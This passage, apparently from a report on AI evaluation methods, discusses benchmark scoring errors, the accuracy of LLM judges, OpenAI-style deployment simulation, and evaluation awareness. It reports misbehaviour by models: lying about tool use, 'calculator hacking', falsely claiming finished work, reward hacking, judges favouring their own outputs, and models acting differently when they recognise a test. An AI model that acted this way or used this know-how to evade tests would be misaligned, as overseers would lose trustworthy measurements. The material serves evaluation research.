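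| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

These five models scored within about 7 points of one another on the first version, but were 22 points apart on the second. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so stricter marking may not be the only reason for the wider gap.

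Comparing these scores with those from ordinary coding tests can't replace METR's method, which applied both standards to the same code. The tests differ in the difficulty of their tasks as well as in scoring. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scores 50.9% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But it scores only 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4, which doesn't use maintainers' judgments either.

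A score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports this share separately. It also notes that a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

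FrontierCode is still an automatic scorer that can make mistakes, because software applies standards that maintainers wrote in advance, and no maintainer reads the models' changes. Cognition claims the benchmark makes 81% fewer errors than an older one, SWE-Bench Pro, but the company's announcement uses this figure for false passes in one place and for both false passes and false failures in another. Cognition also uses the benchmark to rank a model it sells. That model's score fell by more than half in the new version, which doesn't look like favouritism.

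### Tests that reject correct code

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and found a valid fix among them for only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate of such false fails could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI looked for false fails where they were most likely. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

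| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| tests check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that calls the function anything else fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmer fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

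The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that were hard for o3, and it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved none of these 82 but all the others would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for legitimate improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers had considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, which gave the name that the tests expected. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the benchmark's text or solutions from memory. On such problems, a model could gain marks by remembering the answer, even though a correct fix worked out independently would fail.

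OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working separately, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

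This audit found strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions, which could make correct fixes fail, but also tests that checked too little, so that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named this last problem as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. Agents are an inexpensive way to search for broken tests, but they seem to overlook many that are too easy.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Those passes could come from weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions, and the score doesn't show which. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

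### A correct database and a dissatisfied customer

Checking the final state has similar problems. Zhou and colleagues had people play τ-bench's customers and then asked them whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failed, these participants rated 70.6% successful. Of those it had marked as passed, they rated 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

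Customers were about as likely to report success after a conversation that failed the automatic check as after one that passed. The pass rate was 63.6%, so the figures imply that customers considered about 68% of all conversations successful. The two rates are less than 5 points apart, even though the scorer's result differed from the customer's in nearly half of the conversations. Anyone who compared only the rates would have concluded that the scorer worked well.

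Zhou and colleagues also asked the customers about the agent's efficiency, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again, among other things. These ratings matched the automatic check no better, and were almost the same for passed and failed conversations.

Not every disagreement is the scorer's mistake. A customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid, which only the database check would catch. In other cases the agent rightly refuses a request, and a single pass-or-fail score can't distinguish this from completing a task. The participants also had no money at stake, and τ-bench has some known faults. The shop should report separately whether the agent followed the returns policy and whether it satisfied the customer.

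An LLM judge did not match people's ratings. GPT-5.1 scored how human the agent seemed higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the rating scale. It also gave higher scores than people did for whether they would use the agent again, and slightly lower scores for whether the agent had completed the task.

### How closely LLM judges agree with experts

Experts disagree with one another, so no judge can match all of them. Researchers usually compare how well the judge agrees with an expert with how well two experts agree.

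By this standard, the best current judges can do well. In *InsightPro* (November 2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts'. The figure for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.43. Astra fell short only in judging whether an idea was sound, where the experts also agreed least. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) got a similar result for AI-written research reports. Its judge agreed with individual experts' verdicts 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That study used only ten pairs of reports, so the true figure for the judge could easily be 54% or 80%.

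However, a judge can match experts well on average and still rank the candidates in the wrong order. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American doctors compared four AI systems' answers to questions in their own specialties. Most of the questions were real ones from other doctors. Three of the systems then judged the same pairs of answers.

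The judges generally agreed with the doctors on the best system, a specialised medical tool, but disagreed about the rest. The rank correlation with the doctors was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which clearly favoured its own answers, although the doctors had rated them lowest on all five criteria. These figures are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent systems changes the correlation by a third. Two doctors who compared the same answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. A hospital choosing between the three general models would still have needed the doctors' ratings.

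Combining several judges, a common remedy, didn't help here. The language models' combined verdict had a correlation of −0.07 with the doctors' ranking. Judges may share biases, which averaging would leave in place. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges with three people on questions about culture. On the general quality of an answer, the judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other, but on two more subjective criteria the figures were only 58% and 66%. The paper warns against treating agreement among judges as evidence that people would agree with them.

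LLM judges are often too generous. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked answers from an assistant that explains university policy to students. It gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24. It agreed with them on individual answers slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For sticking to the source documents, the averages were nearly equal and kappa was 0.40. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had three LLM judges mark explanations of software failures. On brevity, they passed about 90% of the explanations, while people passed 58%.

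Fluency seems to be one reason judges score answers too high. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges gave students too many marks for mathematical solutions that looked plausible or ended with the right answer. In some cases the judge identified the student's main error but still gave a high mark, so a judge asked to explain its marking may give a good explanation and still get the score wrong.

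But judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on answers to legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The automatic judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. The raters would have passed 28% of the answers it failed (10.8 of 37.9 percentage points), often because the answer was correct but left out a detail. They would have failed 1.4% of the answers it passed (0.9 of 62.1 points). The model therefore scored 62.1% with the judge, but would have scored 72.0% with the raters. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so practising lawyers might apply a different standard.

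A judge's accuracy also depends on who wrote the work. *BenGER* (2026) tested judges on solutions to problems in German law. The main judge's average mark was almost identical to that of reviewers who marked blind. But its marks for whether the result was correct correlated with human marks at 0.76 for solutions by people and only 0.62 for solutions by language models. The judge also passed a stricter test of whether it could replace an expert when marking the human solutions, but failed it when marking the models'. Most evaluators use judges to mark text written by models, so they should check the judges on such text.

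Which people the judge has to match matters just as much. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries rated by both experts and paid crowdworkers. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't simply careless. They apparently valued different qualities in a summary than the experts did. A judge 64 times larger matched the crowdworkers no better. Even if the shop's returns manager agrees with the judge, the engineers still don't know whether customers would.

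### Measuring false passes and false fails

The studies that looked at both kinds of error give very different results:

| Scorer | Who reviewed the work | Passes they rejected | Failures they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program tests, SWE-bench Verified | project maintainers | about half | valid fixes in 1 of 27 tasks |
| Final state, τ-bench | people playing customers | 33% | 70.6% |
| LLM judge, legal questions | two of the paper's authors | 1.4% | 28% |

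The shop's engineers have to measure their own scorer's accuracy because they can't infer it from published rates. They first need reviewers who would accept or reject the work in practice. The employee who approves refunds would judge a refund, and a customer, or someone recruited to play one, would judge whether the conversation solved the problem.

The assistant passed 480 of the 600 test cases and failed 120. The engineers can draw 100 of the passes and 60 of the failures at random, and add 40 old conversations that the shop's human staff handled, with names removed. They shuffle all 200 and hide the source and the automatic verdict from the reviewers, who decide whether each conversation was acceptable and give a reason if it wasn't. At five minutes per conversation and $40 an hour, this costs about $670, or twice that if two people review every conversation.

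The staff conversations provide a baseline, as METR's 47 human changes do. If reviewers accept only 85% of the staff conversations, the shop shouldn't expect them to accept 100% of the assistant's. A second reviewer is worth paying for on at least some of the conversations, because if two reviewers often disagree, the shop hasn't decided which conversations are acceptable, and no scorer can be accurate until it does.

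Suppose the reviewers reject 15 of the 100 passes and accept 12 of the 60 failures. The false-pass rate is then 15% (±7 points) and the false-fail rate is 20% (±10 points). Across all 600 cases, that suggests about 72 false passes and 24 false fails, so the 80% score is about 8 points too high. If the engineers had reviewed only the passes, they would have thought the score was 12 points too high, or 4 points too low if they had reviewed only the failures.

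The engineers should publish both rates next to the score and say who the reviewers were. If they compare two models, they need to measure both rates for each, because a judge may give higher scores to answers in its own model's style, and one model's faults may be easier to miss. They should also look at disputes separately, where a false pass is likely to cost the shop the most.

The reviewers' reasons show what to fix in the scorer. If the database was correct but the assistant gave the wrong delivery date, the scorer should also check what the assistant told the customer. If the judge failed short but complete answers, its instructions should say that short answers are fine. The engineers can then rescore the stored conversations, but they need new reviews to measure the revised scorer's accuracy, just as they do after improving the simulated customer.

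## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour after release

Once the shop's assistant has been in service for a few months, its engineers can test a new version using thousands of messages from real customers. They cut off a real conversation after one of the customer's messages and let the new version write the next reply. The customer's messages up to that point are real, so the engineers don't have to invent them or generate them with a simulated customer.

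OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared such forecasts with how the models behaved in actual use. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

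### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. **Sample openings.** Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps everything up to and including each chosen message and removes the rest.
2. **Write the next reply again.** The new model answers the chosen message, in a set-up as close to the live product as possible.
3. **Look for new failures.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
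4. **Freeze the measures.** The team adds any new failure to its list and fixes the instructions that an LLM judge will use to detect each one.
5. **Forecast.** The share of replayed replies that the judge flags for a failure is the forecast of its rate after release.
6. **Check.** After release, the same judge applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

Because the openings are a random sample, each kind of request appears in the test about as often as in real use, so the results don't need reweighting.

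The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved content the model shouldn't produce, such as harassment. The other nine involved its conduct, such as telling users it is working in the background when it isn't. All were rare, with rates after release between about 2 and 322 per 100,000 replies.

The audit in step 3 has had one success. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a fault OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on replayed conversations and concluded that it would have found the fault before release. However, the fault was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

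Replaying is cheap at the prices assumed earlier. Generating one reply from the middle of a typical conversation would cost the shop about two cents and judging it about two more, so 10,000 replays would cost roughly $430. For the same money, the shop could run only about 1,700 full conversations with a simulated customer.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had another way to predict changes. It kept a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and compared how often the old and new models failed on them. Williams and colleagues checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common:

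| Change in the real rate | Cases | Right with replayed conversations | Right with hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replaying was clearly better than the hard prompts at predicting large changes. However, three of the six large changes that the hard prompts missed concerned extremist content. No model had failed on any of the hard prompts about extremism, so that test could only predict no change. Without that category, replaying got 9 out of 10 large changes right and the hard prompts got 7. For small changes, neither method did much better than guessing.

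Predicting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 are both off by a factor of two. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which seems excellent for events this rare.

But a much simpler method did about as well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 failures, and their average score was no better (p = 0.66). The published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold for both methods. These four failures show how uneven the forecasts were:

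| Failure, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was almost exactly right, while anyone relying on the old rate would have had no warning. The worst miss is in the last row. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the forecast was 21 times too low, so a team that trusted it would have expected the problem to nearly disappear.

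Among failures whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the forecasts were more accurate than the old rate in 8 of 11 cases. This comparison favours the forecasts, because it includes only cases in which the old rate was wrong by at least that much. It also can't guide the choice between the two before release, when nobody knows which rates will change. The forecasts seem most useful as warnings. If a replay predicts a large rise, the team should investigate, but a prediction of no rise isn't very reassuring.

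Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on April 20, one day before they first looked at the outcomes, they registered the new forecasts used in the results above. The first set, the only one made entirely before release, was more accurate than the old rate for 11 of 20 failures and more accurate than the hard prompts for 7 of 9, but neither result was clearly better than chance (p = 0.64 and 0.13). The paper discloses all of this, along with a copying error that had favoured its own method until the team corrected it.

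### Old conversations and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things than they did to the old one, or because the replay doesn't work like the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra replay after release. They had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations, then compared the three rates:

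forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / real rate).

The first bracket measures the effect of using old conversations, because the model and the replay software are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the replay environment. The two errors can cancel each other out, as they can in any lab score.

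The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was a difference between their replay software and the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking was probably affected most because it involves misusing the browser, and a replay that handles the browser differently could easily fail to trigger it.

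This is encouraging because engineers can fix replay software but can't control what people will ask next month. However, the small effect of using old conversations was found in four similar releases of one product. If a new version could make phone calls, people would use it for things that don't appear in old conversations.

Old conversations can go out of date even without a new model. Rates often varied more between weeks of the same release than between releases. Changes to the hidden instructions caused some of this variation, but it still suggests using the most recent conversations available. Williams and colleagues sampled from longer periods and later thought this was probably a mistake.

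The shop can measure its environment error before it has a new version to test by replaying the current assistant on its own past conversations. Suppose the assistant promised a forbidden refund 40 times in 10,000 real replies but only 20 times in 10,000 replays. The replay must be missing something, perhaps a tool or part of the instructions. If the engineers can't find the cause, they can still compare the new version's replays with the current version's. If the new version makes the mistake 30 times on the same openings, up from 20, they should expect real mistakes to rise by about half as well, from 40 to 60, rather than fall to 30.

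The paper gives the rates needed to apply this correction to nine kinds of content. For those nine, the correction lowers GPT-5.4's average error from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold, but nine is too few to show that it works in general.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Replaying real conversations also helps address evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its lab score will be too high.

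Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also used a monitor to search the reasoning behind the replies for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

| Transcripts | Labelled as tests | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
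| AIME mathematics questions | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench programming tasks | 100% | 29.1% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (earning marks without doing the task) | 100% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 99% to 100% of each kind of conventional test as a test. These tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

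The result is strong but has two limits. GPT-5.2 judged finished transcripts when asked, which doesn't show what it recognised while writing the replies. The replayed conversations also came from GPT-5.2, so the earlier replies were in its own style, whereas in a real forecast the new model continues a conversation that its predecessor began.

A new model continuing a replayed conversation might notice that another model wrote the earlier messages. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed to other models. Regenerating up to nine messages at the end of a conversation didn't remove the effect. These results show that the original model leaves traces, but not that a new model would notice the change of author.

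Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families they tested. Later models may therefore recognise replays that GPT-5.2 mistakes for real use.

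Other developers now make similar comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in live traffic. The rates were similar except on tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. The report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

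The clearest evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test comes from telling them that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with an opening sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The bias fell greatly for almost all the models. However, an explicit announcement may have a much larger effect than a passing suspicion.

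The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that directly changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. Researchers weakened features linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. The obvious interpretation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) makes that interpretation less certain. The researchers found the neurons that were most or least active when a model wrote that it was being tested. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary level, the models almost stopped mentioning tests, and one of them, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests. But the change in written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the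 drop in refusals. About half of the drop disappeared when the researchers left alone the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. Some earlier experiments may therefore have weakened refusal as well as awareness of the test.

Simple comparisons are also hard to interpret. In *SayDo* (2026), a November study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Perhaps the suspicion made it more careful, or perhaps the most obviously dangerous tasks looked more like tests and were also easier to refuse. Suspicion didn't always lead to caution. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be correct, but decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

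How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. From version 4.5 to 4.6, the share of tests that the model identified when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only the unprompted mentions would have thought that the model was recognising fewer tests.

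A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a particular style more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then replaced reasoning that mentioned the test with reasoning that didn't. A difference of 7 percentage points in coding style remained in one model and 65 points in another. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models deliberately, the study shows that such a gap can exist but doesn't measure how common it is.

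Looking inside the model doesn't solve this yet. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separated tests from real use in all six models they studied, but the signal hardly predicted which replies would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its answers with a special symbol when it recognised a test, and none of the three kinds of detection tool they tried reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

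Recognising a test can clearly change a model's behaviour, but nobody knows how much it raises a typical score. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect differed in both size and direction between models, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a standard deduction. Tests that the model can't distinguish from real use are safer, and replayed conversations come closest to that.

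### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model uses tools. If an agent edits files and sends network requests, its next step depends on files that have changed since the original conversation and services that now give different answers. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the tools. The new agent issues a command, and the second model writes the response that the real tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, and gave the second model four kinds of help:

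- the original session, so that the same command could get the same result, including any temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run many commands for real
- a searchable collection of earlier commands and the responses to them
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real end of a session and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra help, but 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

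That is a big improvement, but the judge was a single model, GPT-5.4, and the researchers had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to fool it, while also improving the judge. A better check is to compare the simulation's failure rates with the real ones. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the two were close, just about within the margin of error. This shows that the environment was faithful for a model that tends to repeat its own steps, but a new model may take a different path, which makes the original session less useful. OpenAI used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but neither account compares that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

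The shop's most important preparation is to save the state of an order whenever the assistant looks it up. If the engineers replay a March conversation in June against the live database, the parcel that was late in March will have arrived, so a reply that fits the current data would have been wrong in March. Replaying refunds requires a simulated tool that reports success without moving any money.

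### What a match between forecast and outcome leaves out

A replay tests only the next reply. The customer can't react to it, and the old model made any earlier mistakes in the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That is plausible for failures that fit within one reply, such as a hateful remark, but less so for whether the customer's problem gets solved, which is what the shop most wants to know. If the new assistant asks a better first question, the rest of the conversation will be different, and a replay of one reply can't show that. The shop could continue each replay with a simulated customer, but this would bring back the errors of simulated users from that point on.

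The forecasts also leave out a lot of traffic. They cover only the "Thinking" models and people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and everything sent through the API. The main results also exclude the coding agent. People may well use temporary chats for subjects they don't want stored, and certain failures could be most common in some of those subjects. The shop's assistant runs through the API, so none of the published rates describe it.

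A more basic problem is that the same model, GPT-5 Thinking with the same instructions, scores both the forecast and the outcome, so any consistent error will appear in both. Such errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, and the judge correctly flags 8 of these but wrongly flags 30 of the other 99,990. The measured rate would be 38 per 100,000 both before and after release, so the forecast would look perfect even though the measured rate is nearly four times the true one. If the true rate later doubled to 20, the measured rate would rise to only 46, an increase of about a fifth.

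Williams and colleagues say that their judges had passed earlier validation but may be imperfect. The forecasts therefore show that OpenAI can predict its judges' decisions, and people would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies to find out how well those decisions match real misbehaviour. Failures are so rare that a random sample of a few hundred unflagged replies would probably contain none of the ones the judges had missed. Some decisions also depend on the model's written reasoning, for example to tell whether it knew that a claim was false, and these are reliable only if the reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing.

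Finally, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even a million replays without a failure would rule out only rates above 3 in a million. Evaluators still need to search deliberately for a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations.

### Privacy, and what outsiders can use instead

The method needs private conversations, which people wrote to get help, not to test a future model. OpenAI automatically removed account details and identifying information before the analysis, and published only totals. The shop must also protect its customers' privacy, but if it deletes names and order numbers, the assistant can't look up the orders. Its engineers would have to replace each real customer with an invented one, using the same invented details in the messages and the saved order data.

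Privacy also keeps outsiders from repeating the work, because they can read OpenAI's registered forecasts but can't sample the logs or check the rates after release. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether a public collection of chats could replace private logs. The collection was WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by volunteers who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent models and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT's real traffic.

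The public conversations in WildChat worked better than their age might suggest. In the main paper's comparison of three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are useful for a rough picture but too weak to choose between similar models. Individual forecasts could also be far off. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models, found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

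The results were much worse for the six failures connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of that, because the average error across all the failures of conduct was only 3.6-fold. The results were worse because the sampled conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work. About two thirds of them contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

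Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for failures of conduct modestly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error roughly tripled for one failure, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Companies can't share their private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, with a rank correlation of 0.97 over 11 models. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour its own company's style. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but the replacement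 could share that preference.

Sheahan and Carroll want companies to check newer public collections against their private logs, so that outsiders know how far to trust the collections. The most valuable addition to these collections would be sessions in which agents use tools, but these are probably also the hardest to publish, because they can contain an employer's code and files as well as the user's own words. An outside auditor could also write the judge's instructions, and the company could run them on its logs and return only the counts. The auditor would still have to trust the company to sample the logs fairly, but the company would no longer be the only one deciding what counts as a failure.

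## Checking the lab score against a sample of real use

A replayed conversation stops before the customer can answer, so it can't show whether the customer's problem got solved. For that, the shop has to look at real use. The table lists four ways to do so, from the cheapest and safest to the most expensive:

| Check | What changes for customers | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
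| People label a sample of logs | nothing | how often reviewers accept the current assistant's work | how a new version would do |
| The new version runs unseen | nothing | how the new version answers today's messages with live data | how customers react to it |
| Staged release | a few get the new version first, with people checking | whether common or serious mistakes turn up in use | whether customers do better than before |
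| Randomised trial | a share chosen by lot gets the new version | whether the new version causes better results | harms too rare for the number of customers |

### Labelling a sample of logs

In the simplest check, reviewers read a random sample of real conversations and decide whether the assistant did its job. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ran a similar check on AI Consult, a tool that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and comments on possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen cases from the tool's first version. Penda's quality team rated 99 of the tool's comments on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding) and gave none less than 3.

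That is a good result, but by the rule of three, 99 cases without harm rule out only rates of harm above about 3%. At that rate, a network with 1,000 visits a day could still have 30 harmful comments a day if the tool commented on every visit. In the early deployment, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, which a test of the model alone would have missed. Penda therefore redesigned the tool to run in the background and interrupt only for serious problems.

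A good average can hide poor results in one group. In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, Meng (2026) put 27 questions to a digital receptionist in a financial institution's lobby, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24. But on five of the questions, the scores for the best and worst languages differed by at least 3 points, and in one case by 9. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. The shop could miss a problem with disputes in the same way. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain only about 30 disputes, too few to estimate their pass rate to within 15 points.

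### Correcting the judge with 300 human labels

People would take months to read 10,000 conversations, while an LLM judge can do it for about $225 at the prices assumed earlier. The shop can combine the large sample labelled by the judge with a small one labelled by people.

Suppose the judge passes 88% of 10,000 logged conversations. People also label 300 of them, chosen at random. Among these 300, the judge passes 20 that people fail and fails 2 that people pass. The judge is therefore (20 − 2)/300 = 6 points too generous on average, and the corrected pass rate is 88 − 6 = 82%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference:

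corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all logs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled sample.

Both terms have sampling error. For the judge's pass rate, the variance is 0.88 × 0.12/10,000 = 0.000011. For the correction, the difference between the labels is −1 in 20 cases, +1 in 2 cases and 0 in the other 278, so the variance is

(22/300 − 0.06²)/300 = 0.000232.

The sum is 0.000243. Its square root is 0.0156, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±3.1 points. Using only the 300 human labels would give ±4.3. Without the judge, people would have to label about 600 conversations to get ±3.1, and the extra 300 would cost $1,000.

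The method works here because the judge and the reviewers agree on 278 of the 300 conversations. τ-bench's automatic check disagreed with the people playing customers nearly half the time. If the judge were that inaccurate, the margin would be nearly ±8 points, and the shop would do better to ignore the judge's scores. Refined versions of the method give the automatic score less weight when it is inaccurate.

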